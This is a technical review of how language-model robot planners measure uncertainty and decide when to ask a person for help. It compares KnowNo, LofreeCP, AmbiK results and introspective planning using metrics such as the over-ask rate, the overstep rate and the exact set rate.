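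Other ambiguities disappear with some common sense. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, present a dataset of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version. They call an instruction ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences. They then sort the instructions by what is needed to resolve them:

- **Preferences (42%).** Only the person knows the answer, such as which of two mugs to use for coffee, so the robot should ask.
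- **Common sense (42.5%).** The robot should know that a toaster is the thing to toast bread in.
- **Safety (15.5%).** The robot should know to heat food on a microwave-safe plate.

They reason that people expect robots to follow the conventions of ordinary conversation. Someone who wants unwashed vegetables in a salad has to say so, and a robot that asks whether to wash them is a nuisance.

By this standard, the question in KnowNo's microwave example is unneeded. Ren and colleagues want the robot to ask which bowl to use, but only the plastic bowl is safe in a microwave. Liang and colleagues also describe this kind of instruction as clear once safety is considered. Ivanova and colleagues add, however, that an obvious question is less objectionable when it concerns safety, and a needless question about a metal bowl does far less harm than a fire.

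These distinctions give a rough lower limit on KnowNo's unneeded requests. Ivanova and colleagues count 170 ambiguous instructions among the 300 in KnowNo's kitchen dataset, or 57%. With PaLM-2L, KnowNo asked for help on 67% of kitchen tasks. If those trials had the same share of ambiguous instructions, the robot asked for help with a clear instruction on at least 10% of all tasks. The full share of unneeded requests is probably higher, because KnowNo draws its kitchen instructions evenly from seven types, two of which accept more than one answer.

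### Two planners with the same help rate

The help rate doesn't show which tasks the robot asks about. In the ten invented tasks below, the first four instructions are clear. The other six each fit two objects, and the person wants the one listed first.

| Instruction: "Bring me…" | Objects that fit | Planner A's set | Planner B's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Coke | Coke | Coke | Coke |
| the apple | apple | apple | apple, orange |
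| the sponge | sponge | sponge | sponge, cloth |
| the water | water | water | water, tea |
| that soda | Coke, Pepsi | Coke, Pepsi | Coke, Pepsi |
| that fruit | orange, apple | orange, apple | orange, apple |
| those chips | rice, jalapeño | rice, jalapeño | rice, jalapeño |
| that bowl | metal, plastic | metal, plastic | metal |
| that mug | glass, ceramic | ceramic mug, plate | ceramic |
| that spoon | wooden, steel | steel spoon, fork | steel |

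Both planners ask on six tasks and fail on the last two. Planner A fails there because it offers the wrong options, and planner B because it guesses wrongly. Their average set size is also the same, at 1.6. Finer measures tell them apart:

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-ask rate | Share of clear tasks on which the robot asks | 0% | 75% |
| Overstep rate | Share of unaided decisions that are wrong | 0% | 50% |
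| Exact set rate | Share of sets that contain all the valid options and nothing else | 80% | 40% |
| Non-compliant contamination rate | Share of sets with an option that doesn't fit the instruction | 20% | 30% |
| Correct help rate | Share of tasks on which the robot is right to ask or right not to | 100% | 40% |
| Set size correctness | Options in both the prediction set and the correct set, divided by options in either, averaged over preference tasks | 0.78 | 0.75 |

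Liang and colleagues introduced the first four measures to detect mistakes that the success rate and help rate don't reveal. For example, a robot told to bring the soda might ask whether to bring a Coke, a Sprite or an apple, even though an apple isn't a soda.

The over-ask and overstep rates need to be read together, because a robot that never asks has an over-ask rate of zero, and one that asks about nearly everything has few unaided decisions to get wrong. The overstep rate also leaves out lucky guesses. Planner B could not have known that the person wanted the metal bowl, but its decision doesn't count as an overstep because the guess was correct.

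The exact set rate accounts for both missing and extra options, but it counts a set with one extra option the same as a set with three. It can also give a better score to a robot that asks an unneeded question. For "Bring me a cola", the exact set is Coke and Pepsi, so a robot that keeps only the Coke and brings it without asking scores worse than one that keeps both and asks. The over-ask rate doesn't count this question as unneeded either if the task is labelled ambiguous.

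Contamination rates don't account for missing options, so an empty set counts as clean. Liang and colleagues also define an unsafe contamination rate, the share of sets with a potentially unsafe option, and an unsafe rate, how often the robot is certain about an unsafe action. The difference matters because a person can still reject an unsafe option that the robot only offers.

The last two measures in the table come from Ivanova and colleagues. Correct help rate does not depend on what the robot asks, so planner A gets a perfect score even when it offers a plate instead of a mug. The average also depends on the mix of tasks, because a robot that never asks is right on every clear, common-sense and safety task and wrong on every preference task. The figures therefore need to be separated by task type, as Ivanova and colleagues do. Set size correctness compares the contents of the sets as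 well as their size. The two planners score almost the same on it because it excludes the clear tasks, where planner B asks all of its unneeded questions.

Ivanova and colleagues define two more measures. Ambiguity differentiation is the share of instruction pairs for which the ambiguous version produces a larger prediction set than the clear one. Both versions use the same scene, which isolates the effect of the wording. However, a planner whose set grows from two options to three passes the test even though it asks for help both times. Intent coverage rate is the share of keywords from the intended action that appear in the prediction set. Because it gives credit for partly right actions, it differs from the coverage that conformal prediction guarantees.

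### Summary measures and empty sets

Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, compare planners by varying the threshold from almost 0 to 0.7, plotting the success rate against the help rate, and measuring the area under the curve. A larger area means more success for the same amount of help. This measure avoids judging a planner by a single success target, but it gives weight to success rates that no user would accept. It also doesn't show whether the questions concern ambiguous tasks, since planners A and B would occupy the same point on the plot.

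Ambiguity limits this area as well. With π = 0.6 and two equally likely meanings, the best possible planner succeeds on 70% of tasks without help, and its success rate rises linearly to 100% at a help rate of 60%. The area under that curve is 1 − π²/4, or 0.91, so an area below 1 does not necessarily indicate a fault in the planner.

For tasks with several steps, *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports a "verification rate", the share of missions that the robot plans without help. This rate does not measure whether the plan is right, and it treats a mission with one question the same as a mission with ten. The missions are clearly specified, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key", so nearly all the requests come from the model's uncertainty.

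Published help rates are not fully comparable because papers treat empty sets differently. In KnowNo, an empty set triggers help. Ivanova and colleagues, Mullen and Manocha, and the CoFineLLM paper follow Liang and colleagues in counting only sets with more than one action, although their robots also stop to ask when the set is empty. If a robot has one action left in 70% of decisions, several in 20% and none in 10%, its help rate is 30% if empty sets count and 20% if they don't. Empty sets can also improve the correct help rate, because an empty set on a clear task counts as a correct decision not to ask, even though the robot has stopped to wait for a person.

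## Which model outputs make good confidence scores?

The threshold rule works with any number that ranks the candidate actions. Researchers have tried four such scores: the probability of an answer letter, the probability of the whole sentence describing the action, the share of repeated replies that name the action, and a confidence level the model writes out. A useful score rarely puts the right action near the bottom, and it keeps wrong actions below the threshold.

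### Letters and whole sentences

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo's letter scores with two sentence scores on their simulated tabletop tasks. They used PaLM-2L, the same lists of options and a success target of 85% throughout. For the sentence scores, they ended the prompt with "I will" and calculated how likely the model was to continue with each option. The first score is the raw probability, which multiplies the probabilities of the sentence's k tokens. The second is perplexity, which corrects for length by averaging over the tokens:

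perplexity = exp(−(1/k) × sum of the log probabilities of the k tokens).

If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 10-token sentence has a raw probability of 0.107 and a 14-token sentence has 0.044. The longer sentence looks less than half as likely, although both have a perplexity of 1.25.

Each cell below gives the help rate, then the average set size.

| Ambiguity | Variance in option length | Letter probability | Raw sentence probability | Perplexity |
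|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute ("the receptacle") | 1.52 | 18%, 1.18 | 32%, 1.33 | 36%, 1.35 |
| Spatial ("next to the bowl") | 2.81 | 69%, 2.23 | 82%, 2.50 | 88%, 2.67 |
| Numeric ("a few blocks") | 8.51 | 79%, 2.17 | 100%, 4.06 | 100%, 4.06 |

On numeric tasks, the sentence scores were hardly better than random scores, which would need sets of 4.25 options to reach the same target. Ren and colleagues note that sentence scores get worse as option lengths vary more. Lengths vary most in numeric tasks because naming three bowls takes more words than naming two. "A few" could mean either number, but the three-bowl option gets a lower raw probability just because it is longer. Using one threshold for all scenarios probably makes this worse, because raw sentence probabilities don't add up to 1 within a scenario. Scenarios with long options therefore lower the threshold, and nearly every option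 passes in scenarios with short ones.

Length bias can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity corrects for length and did no better. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format itself makes the model's confidence more accurate. This may be because the model sees all the options before it picks a letter, whereas the "I will" prompt doesn't show them.

Letter scores can also be biased towards particular letters. GPT-3.5, as described earlier, favoured D and E over A and B. Suppose the unbiased scores would be 0.6 for the right action, 0.3 for a rival and 0.1 for the rest, but the model gives the letter E three times the weight it should. If the right action is option E, its score rises to 0.82. If the rival is option E, the right action's score falls to 0.38 and the rival's rises to 0.56. Shuffling the options keeps the bias from always favouring the same kind of action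 but turns it into random noise, and the orders that reduce the right action's score lower the threshold. Averaging each action's score over several orders would reduce the noise, but each extra order would require another query. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2L differ in other ways too, so the bias may not account for the whole gap between their help rates of 86% and 67%.

*CommCP* (2026) still uses letter scores. It describes a system for teams of robots that explore a building to answer questions. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) gives a probability for each of four answer letters. The robot multiplies each probability by the probability that the model replies "Yes" when asked if it is confident given the current view. It accepts an answer only if exactly one product is above a cutoff. Yuan and colleagues also apply conformal prediction to a vision-language model's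 probabilities, which they describe as potentially unreliable.

### Counting repeated answers

Letter and sentence scores both require token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. In November 2026, *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested three small models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, whose weights are public. Each model ran in two configurations, one that reasoned briefly before answering and one that answered at once. Only Gemma without reasoning returned usable token probabilities, so a robot built on any of the other five configurations can't use KnowNo's score.

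The simplest substitute is to query the model many times and count how often it names each action. Ren and colleagues tried this with 20 prompts per scenario, each containing a different random selection of worked examples. At lenient success targets, the robot succeeded often while asking few questions. But the method took 20 times as much computation, and in some scenarios the right action appeared in none of the 20 replies and so scored zero. Past a certain point, asking for more help no longer raised the success rate.

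The right action can easily score zero when scores are based on how often the model chooses each action across repeated replies. If the model gives the right action a 5% chance on each reply, 20 independent replies will miss it 36% of the time. If each reply is the model's most likely letter, an action that comes a close second every time also scores zero, whereas its letter score might be 0.45. Ren and colleagues built prediction sets from these frequencies by adding actions until their total frequency reached a cutoff. Under KnowNo's rule, zeros would instead lead to more questions. With 400 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, 60 zeros among the right actions would lower the threshold to zero, and the robot would ask for help every time.

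In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculate that estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes (1.96 / (2 × 0.01))², or 9,604, samples per question. With 30 samples, the margin of error is about 18 points. They argue that conformal prediction doesn't need precise estimates because it uses only the order of the scores. On 2,000 trivia questions, they found that the answers Llama-2-7B gave more often also had higher average probabilities.

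Ties are a bigger problem for the order. Twenty samples allow only 21 different frequencies, so many answers share a score, and the rule has to keep or drop them together. To fix this, Su and colleagues developed LofreeCP, short for "logit-free conformal prediction" (logits are the raw outputs that a model converts into probabilities). Its nonconformity score for an answer y is

−F(y) + λ₁H − λ₂S(y).

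- **F(y)** is the share of samples that gave answer y.
- **H** is the entropy of the samples, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is the same for every answer to a question and is higher when the samples disagree, so it separates answers with equal frequencies in different questions.
- **S(y)** is the similarity in meaning between y and the most frequent answer. It separates answers with equal frequencies in the same question, and the method leaves it out for the most frequent answer itself.

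The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the last two terms count. For example, suppose the model's answer is to fetch the Coke in six of ten samples, the Pepsi in two and the sponge in two. Frequency alone ranks the Pepsi and the sponge equally. With H at 0.41, both weights at 0.1, and similarities to the Coke answer of 0.8 for the Pepsi and 0.4 for the sponge, the nonconformity scores are −0.56 for the Coke, −0.24 for the Pepsi and −0.20 for the sponge. The Pepsi's lower score ranks it above the sponge, as it should if the person asked for a drink.

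However, similarity can mislead a robot. "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" differs by only one word from "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave", so the dangerous option would get nearly the full similarity bonus.

The extra terms break ties. On trivia questions with 20 samples each and a coverage target of 80%, the average set held nearly 6.5 answers with frequency alone and 4.27 with all three terms. With Llama-2-13B, LofreeCP also produced slightly smaller sets than KnowNo's rule applied to answer probabilities, averaging 2.19 answers against 2.25 at a target of 80% and 1.43 against 1.59 at 75%. On a second set of questions, LofreeCP's sets were larger at a target of 65% (5.33 against 4.61) but smaller at 60% (2.68 against 3.01).

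In these tests, the rival scores were length-adjusted probabilities of whole answers, and a similar kind of score did badly in KnowNo's comparison. Su and colleagues' test on multiple-choice exam questions is closer to a robot planner's task. Across 16 subjects, LofreeCP had the smallest sets outright in nine and tied for the smallest in three, while KnowNo's rule tied for the smallest in three and never had the smallest outright. Su and colleagues tuned LofreeCP's two weights on separate labelled data, which gave it an advantage over KnowNo's rule. The models they tested date from 2023.

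LofreeCP can't fully solve the problem of missing answers. If the right answer never appears among the samples, its nonconformity score is infinite. If this happens in more than a fraction ε of calibration cases, no finite threshold can meet the target. Su and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B, a weaker model, could produce sets only at higher error rates than the Llama-2 models.

Sample frequencies don't show which tasks need a question if the model gives the same reply every time it is sampled on a scenario. The right action then has a frequency of 1 when the model is correct and 0 when it is wrong. If the model is wrong in more than a share ε of calibration scenarios, KnowNo's rule sets the threshold to 0 and the robot always asks. If it is wrong less often, the threshold is 1 and the robot never asks.

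### Confidence stated in words

A model can also write its confidence in its reply, which works with any model and needs only one query. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a percentage from 0 to 100, as in "Confidence: 80%". The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Ten phrases allow at most ten different scores, so ties are common here too. If the plastic bowl and the metal one both get "Almost certain", the threshold can't separate them.

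*Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies models that operate computer screens, summarises the usual view that token probabilities and agreement between samples often track performance better than stated confidence, which is easier to obtain but tends to be too high and poorly matched to correctness.

Ren and colleagues tested two written formats that give no score. In one, called Binary, the model proposes an action and labels it "Certain" or "Uncertain". In the other, Prompt Set, it lists every option that could be right. Prompt Set did worst of all the methods, succeeding on only 35% of spatial tasks, while Binary did well at some success levels. Neither format lets the user choose a success target, because neither has a threshold to adjust. A stated percentage does allow this, since conformal prediction can use it like any other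 score.

### Does AmbiK show that model probabilities are poor scores?

Ivanova and colleagues conclude from their AmbiK benchmark that model probabilities probably do not approximate uncertainty well enough. The benchmark's 1,000 pairs of instructions are much harder than KnowNo's tasks. Its scenes contain about 23 objects on average, compared with three or four in KnowNo's, and its plans average more than seven steps.

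They tested three conformal methods: KnowNo, LofreeCP, and LAP, which multiplies KnowNo's scores by a feasibility score. They also ran Binary and a "No Help" planner that never asks for help. They calibrated on 100 examples with a success target of 80% and tested on 800. The main models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, all released in 2023 or 2024.

Each cell shows the help rate, then the intent coverage rate, which is the share of keywords from the intended action that appear in the prediction set. Intent coverage is the benchmark's closest equivalent to a success rate.

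| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 0%, 28% | 0%, 6% | 0%, 16% | 0%, 12% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0%, 9% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 7% | 0%, 6% |
| KnowNo, Llama-2-7B | 58%, 32% | 56%, 32% | 54%, 32% | 56%, 26% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52%, 36% | 50%, 17% | 52%, 16% | 52%, 18% |
| LAP, GPT-3.5 | 0%, 2% | 0%, 1% | 0%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| LAP, GPT-4 | 0%, 8% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 7% | 0%, 7% |
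| LAP, Llama-2-7B | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8%, 29% | 8%, 13% | 9%, 17% | 8%, 22% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-3.5 | 34%, 18% | 24%, 15% | 40%, 16% | 26%, 13% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22%, 14% | 18%, 12% | 27%, 11% | 19%, 9% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100%, 53% | 99%, 47% | 100%, 46% | 100%, 53% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75%, 44% | 77%, 29% | 77%, 25% | 81%, 30% |

A good planner would ask about preferences and rarely about anything else, but none of these planners did. With GPT-3.5 and LofreeCP, the robot asked about preferences less often than about clear instructions. No method reached 20% on set size correctness, which measures the overlap between the prediction set and the correct set.

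The evidence against model probabilities is intent coverage, which was mostly higher for Binary and LofreeCP than for KnowNo and LAP. Binary covered 69% of the keywords on clear tasks with GPT-4. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the low help rates to overconfidence, since GPT models tend to give their first choice a far higher score than the rest. Their explanation is plausible, but the results don't show that frequencies or written labels are better confidence scores.

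First, LofreeCP uses no model probabilities and was no better at telling ambiguous tasks from clear ones. Ambiguity differentiation, the share of pairs in which the ambiguous version gets the larger set, was 27% for KnowNo and 28% for LofreeCP with GPT-3.5, 16% and 20% with GPT-4, and 40% and 44% with Llama-3-8B. With Llama-2-7B, KnowNo was far ahead, at 29% against 3%. (The paper's text says that only LofreeCP reached 10%, which contradicts its own table.)

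Intent coverage also depends on which actions the model proposes. The AmbiK prompts offer four options and leave out KnowNo's fifth, "an option not listed here". If none of the four is right, no confidence score can put the right action in the prediction set.

Some of the published figures also conflict with each other:

- By the benchmark's definition, a pair counts towards ambiguity differentiation only if the clear version's set isn't empty. The ambiguous version's set must then hold at least two actions, which triggers a question. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 should therefore have asked on at least 27% of ambiguous tasks, but its reported help rate is 0%.
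- Binary and No Help use the same prompt to produce their single action, yet with GPT-4 their intent coverage on clear tasks is 69% and 0%.
- The calibration value listed for KnowNo is 0.26 with Llama-2-7B and 1.00 with GPT-4. If these values are q̂, the Llama-2-7B threshold is 0.74 and no set could hold two actions, but the robot asked on more than half of its tasks. If they are the thresholds themselves, about 80% of right actions scored 1.00 with GPT-4 during calibration, which is hard to square with an intent coverage of 9% or less.

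The labels are also open to some doubt. Derner checked 80 AmbiK instructions without seeing the labels and agreed with them on 34 of the 40 clear instructions and 36 of the 40 ambiguous ones.

Ivanova and colleagues also reran the methods on KnowNo's 300 kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a later version of the model Ren and colleagues had used:

| Method | Help rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
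| KnowNo | 85% | 79% |
| LAP | 31% | 17% |
| LofreeCP | 27% | 14% |
| Binary | 99% | not reported |
| No Help | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo's help and success rates are close to the original 86% and 87%. The other two conformal methods missed the 80% target by more than 60 percentage points. Poor scores can't explain this, because conformal prediction compensates for them by asking for more help, and these methods asked for less. More likely causes are correct actions missing from the options, calibration data that didn't match the test tasks, or a fault in the setup. No Help's 0% success rate is also suspicious, since a planner that always took its first choice succeeded on 62% of these tasks with PaLM-2L. The rerun therefore doesn't show that LofreeCP is a poor method, but it also gives no reason to prefer it to letter probabilities.

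### Comparisons on newer models

*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared letter scores with stated confidence on KnowNo's tasks. It used Llama-3.3-70B for the kitchen tasks and a smaller Llama model for the tabletop ones. For each score, it measured the rank correlation with task success (0 for an uninformative score, 1 for a perfect ordering) and the area under the curve of success rate against help rate. Each cell gives the correlation, then the area.

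| Score | Kitchen | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probability of the best option | 0.336, 0.395 | 0.302, 0.351 |
| Confidence stated directly | 0.221, 0.236 | 0.328, 0.293 |
| Confidence stated for several plans at once | 0.254, 0.286 | 0.155, 0.146 |
| Confidence stated in a separate chat | 0.111, 0.120 | 0.282, 0.301 |
| Probability of "yes" in a separate chat | 0.181, 0.094 | not tested |

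Letter probabilities had a larger area than every form of stated confidence in both settings, although directly stated confidence had a slightly higher correlation on the tabletop tasks. This is the clearest evidence against AmbiK's conclusion. In the last row, the probability of "yes" did worse than most of the written answers, so a token probability isn't automatically a good score. All the correlations are modest, and the comparison covers only the best option's score, while the help rate also depends on the runner-up.

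Yin and colleagues supplemented the letter score by asking the model specifically whether the instruction was clear enough to identify one object and one location. On the kitchen tasks, this yes-or-no answer had a higher correlation than the letter score (0.433 against 0.336) but a slightly smaller area (0.371 against 0.395). Combining the two raised the area to 0.501. They also trained small networks to predict ambiguity and success from a language model's internal activations. Their full method, which adds a measure of how familiar the task is, reached correlations of 0.454 in the kitchen and 0.635 on the tabletop, but it needs labelled examples and new training for each new set of tasks.

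Derner's study is the most recent, but it scores instructions rather than candidate actions. The model classifies each instruction as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot executes it, asks or refuses, depending on the penalty for each possible mistake. For example, the penalty is 1 for asking an unneeded question and 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction.

One of the scores is a vote over ten sampled answers. If n of them name a condition, its estimated probability is (n + ν) / (10 + 4ν), where ν is a small number, fitted to calibration data, that leaves some probability for conditions nobody voted for. With Derner's costs, the robot executes only if

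P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe).

When all ten votes say "clear", this becomes 10 + ν > 25ν, so the robot acts only if ν is below 5/12. If most votes are unanimous, the value of ν determines whether the robot acts on nearly all clear instructions or asks about all of them. For two of the six model configurations, a robot relying on the vote alone never executed a clear instruction.

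Derner avoids this by combining the vote with three ratings between 0 and 1 that the model gives for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression, fitted on 432 labelled household instructions, turns them into probabilities. On household instructions, the average penalty was 0.28 per item, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for robots that asked the model directly what to do or followed its plan. The robot executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the simpler robots had no labelled data and Derner chose the candidate methods and the selection rule after seeing test results. The combined score takes eleven model replies per decision, while a version that replaces the vote with a single set of stated probabilities takes two.

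## Does reasoning before scoring reduce unneeded requests?

Introspective planning, a method developed by Liang and colleagues, reduced unneeded requests in their tests. Before the language model scores the candidate actions, it writes a short explanation of which ones fit the instruction, guided by explanations of similar tasks that a person has labelled. With GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) and a success target of 85%, the robot asked for help on 63.0% of tasks, compared with 77.5% for KnowNo. Its over-ask rate was 6.4%, compared with 51.3% for KnowNo. But the method adds human labels as well as reasoning, and studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reasoning alone can make answer-letter probabilities less informative.

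### How introspective planning works

The method relies on a knowledge base, a library of explained examples that the system builds before the robot starts work.

1. A person marks every valid option in each of 400 training tasks. For example, if the instruction is "Put that drink in the top drawer" and the counter holds an orange soda and a Pepsi, both drinks are valid.
2. The model receives the task, the options and the right answers, and writes a rationale, which is a short explanation of why those answers are right. Here the rationale would be that the instruction doesn't say which drink to move.
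3. The system stores all of this under an embedding of the instruction, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

When the robot receives a new instruction, the system uses the knowledge base as follows.

4. It finds the three stored instructions whose embeddings are most similar to the new one and adds those examples to the prompt.
5. The model lists candidate actions for the new task and explains which of them fit.
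6. A further prompt includes this explanation and asks for a single letter. Scoring and calibration then work as in KnowNo.

In one case, the new instruction was to dry an iPad in the microwave. The three retrieved examples were about drying a shirt in the microwave, warming food on plates and microwaving a bowl. The model explained that microwaving an electronic device is unsafe and chose "an option not listed here".

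Step 2 gives the model the right answers because without them it sometimes writes a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, which can then lead to mistakes on later tasks. A rationale written to fit a known answer may still give the wrong reason, but it supports the right action.

The search in step 4 compares only the instructions, not the scenes. It retrieves the same examples for "Place the bowl in the microwave" whether there is one bowl on the counter or two, so the model still has to check the scene.

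The success guarantee still holds, because the calibration tasks go through the same retrieval and reasoning as new ones. However, the calibration tasks must not be in the knowledge base. A task in both would retrieve its own correct answer and get an unusually high score, which would make the threshold too strict for new tasks. Liang and colleagues used 400 tasks for each purpose, so doing the same would require labeling 800.

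A smaller knowledge base may be enough. In tests with GPT-3.5, about 100 examples gave satisfactory results on ordinary kitchen tasks, and using more than 200 brought little or no improvement, even on harder tasks involving safety. These tests measured the success rate and the exact set rate, but not the help rate.

The extra reasoning roughly doubles the cost. On one set of kitchen tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo cost $4.80 and introspective planning cost $9.80. Introspective planning also had the model write about three times as much text (104,000 tokens instead of 35,000), which would make the robot slower to respond.

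### Which requests disappeared?

Liang and colleagues compared the two methods on two sets of 200 test tasks. Mobile Manipulation contains kitchen instructions of the same types as KnowNo's. Safe Mobile Manipulation adds situations such as choosing a tray that won't melt in the oven. All results below use a success target of 85%.

| Tasks and model | Method | Success | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Overstep rate | Exact set rate |
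|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, GPT-4 Turbo | KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| | Introspective | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Safe, GPT-3.5 | KnowNo | 84.5% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 27.3% | 10.0% |
| | Introspective | 85.0% | 71.5% | 9.0% | 26.3% | 51.0% |
| Mobile, GPT-4 Turbo | KnowNo | 83.0% | 72.0% | 47.6% | 37.5% | 37.0% |
| | Introspective | 83.0% | 60.5% | 3.2% | 25.3% | 53.5% |
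| Mobile, GPT-3.5 | KnowNo | 83.0% | 74.5% | 61.9% | 58.8% | 25.0% |
| | Introspective | 85.0% | 59.5% | 11.1% | 36.6% | 51.5% |

Introspective planning also had a higher threshold than KnowNo, as we would expect if the explanations raised the correct action's score in the scenarios where it had been lowest.

The percentages show roughly which requests disappeared. On the Safe tasks, every over-ask rate matches a whole number of tasks out of 78 (40 out of 78 is 51.3%, and 5 out of 78 is 6.4%), which implies that 78 of the 200 instructions were clear and 122 were ambiguous. With GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo asked for help on 155 tasks, with about 40 requests unneeded and 115 on ambiguous instructions. Introspective planning asked on 126 tasks, with about 5 requests unneeded and 121 on ambiguous instructions.

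The same method gives 63 clear and 137 ambiguous instructions for Mobile Manipulation. Each cell below shows the number for KnowNo, then for introspective planning.

| Tasks and model | Unneeded requests | Requests on ambiguous tasks | Wrong unaided decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, GPT-4 Turbo | 40 → 5 | 115 → 121 | 16 → 16 |
| Mobile, GPT-4 Turbo | 30 → 2 | 114 → 119 | 21 → 20 |
| Mobile, GPT-3.5 | 39 → 7 | 110 → 112 | 30 → 30 |

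These are estimates, because some of the published rates don't fit the counts exactly. On the Safe tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo acted without asking for help on 45 tasks, and no whole number of mistakes out of 45 gives an overstep rate of 35.3%. The table leaves out the Safe tasks with GPT-3.5 because those figures conflict more seriously, implying that introspective planning asked about 136 ambiguous tasks when there were only 122. The Mobile Manipulation counts of clear and ambiguous tasks are consistent for every method tested, so they are better evidence that unneeded requests nearly disappeared.

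The overstep rate in the last column fell because the robot acted alone more often while making about the same number of mistakes. On the Safe tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, about 16 of the 45 decisions it made alone were wrong with KnowNo, compared with 16 of 74 with introspective planning. The number of mistakes barely changed because calibration fixes the overall share of failures, so a user who wants fewer mistakes has to raise the success target. With introspective planning, the robot was also certain about an unsafe action on three tasks instead of two, although a difference of one task could easily be chance.

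On the Safe tasks, a robot that asked about every ambiguous instruction and no clear ones would have a help rate of 61%. Introspective planning with GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 63%, so there were hardly any unneeded requests left to remove. Its questions could still improve, because 27.5% of its prediction sets contained an option that didn't fit the instruction, compared with 51.0% for KnowNo.

### Why did the robot do better without the guarantee?

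Liang and colleagues also tested a simpler version without a threshold, which they call direct prediction. After the explanation, the model lists every option it considers valid, and the robot acts if there is only one. On the Safe tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, direct prediction succeeded 96.5% of the time with an over-ask rate of zero, and 93.0% of its sets were exactly right. The conformal version succeeded 87.5% of the time, and 58.0% of its sets were exactly right.

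The over-ask rate of zero and the help rate of 67.5% can't both be correct, because that help rate means 135 requests and there were only 122 ambiguous tasks. The Mobile Manipulation figures are consistent and show the same pattern. With GPT-4 Turbo, both versions asked about 2 of the 63 clear tasks. Direct prediction asked about 135 of the 137 ambiguous ones and failed on 1 task, while the conformal version asked about 119 and failed on 34 tasks.

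Part of this gap comes from the success target. A robot calibrated for 85% success may fail on 30 tasks in 200, and under the rule it uses much of that allowance to ask for help less often. A fairer comparison would set the target near 97%, where the conformal version would ask for help more often and fail less.

The form of the score probably matters too. In the conformal version, the model has to answer with one letter even if it has named two valid options in its explanation. Suppose the model explains that the Coke and the Pepsi both fit, then gives the Coke's letter 0.93 and the Pepsi's 0.05. At a threshold of 0.15, the robot fetches the Coke without asking. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would keep the Pepsi, but it would also admit wrong actions in other cases. Direct prediction avoids this because the model can list both letters.

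Direct prediction comes with no guarantee, but a user could test it on new labelled tasks. If it succeeded on 193 of 200, as it did on the Safe tasks, the user could be 99% confident that its long-run success rate was above 92%. Like conformal prediction, this assumes that future tasks come from the same source. The main limitation is that the user has no threshold to adjust if the success rate is too low. Auto-CoT, which automatically selects varied worked examples, also lacks a threshold. With GPT-3.5, it succeeded on only 44% of the Safe tasks, whereas KnowNo reached 84.5% with the same model by asking more questions.

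The version mentioned earlier that scores whole sets of options also lets the model name several at once, but it was too conservative. Five options have 32 possible subsets, including the empty one, and the model scores each subset separately. The rule keeps every subset that reaches the threshold, and the robot acts only if these subsets together contain exactly one option.

This makes it easy to trigger a question. Suppose the subset with only the Coke scores 0.80, the subset with the Coke and the Pepsi scores 0.30, and the threshold is 0.25. Both subsets pass, so the robot asks, even though the right answer scores much higher. Letter scores add up to 1, so if one option scored 0.80, the rest could score at most 0.20, which is below the threshold. Subset scores don't have to add up to 1, so any of the 31 other subsets can also pass and cause a question.

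### Did the reasoning or the human labels help?

Unlike KnowNo, introspective planning has the model reason before it scores and shows it examples with human-approved answers. Liang and colleagues' other baselines help separate these two effects. They use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

The closest comparison is Retrieval-Q-CoT, which also retrieves reasoning about similar tasks, but the model wrote that reasoning without seeing the right answers. The table shows exact set rates, all without a threshold.

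| Method | Safe, GPT-4 Turbo | Safe, GPT-3.5 | Mobile, GPT-4 Turbo | Mobile, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the valid options, no reasoning | 73.5% | 47.0% | 76.0% | 44.5% |
| Reason, then list them | 79.0% | 55.5% | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Retrieve reasoning written without the answers | 81.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Introspective planning | 93.0% | 80.0% | 94.5% | 78.5% |

Adding reasoning raised the exact set rate by 5 to 9 percentage points. Replacing the unchecked reasoning with rationales based on human labels raised it by a further 10 to 33 points, and the effect was larger for the weaker model. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on the labels.

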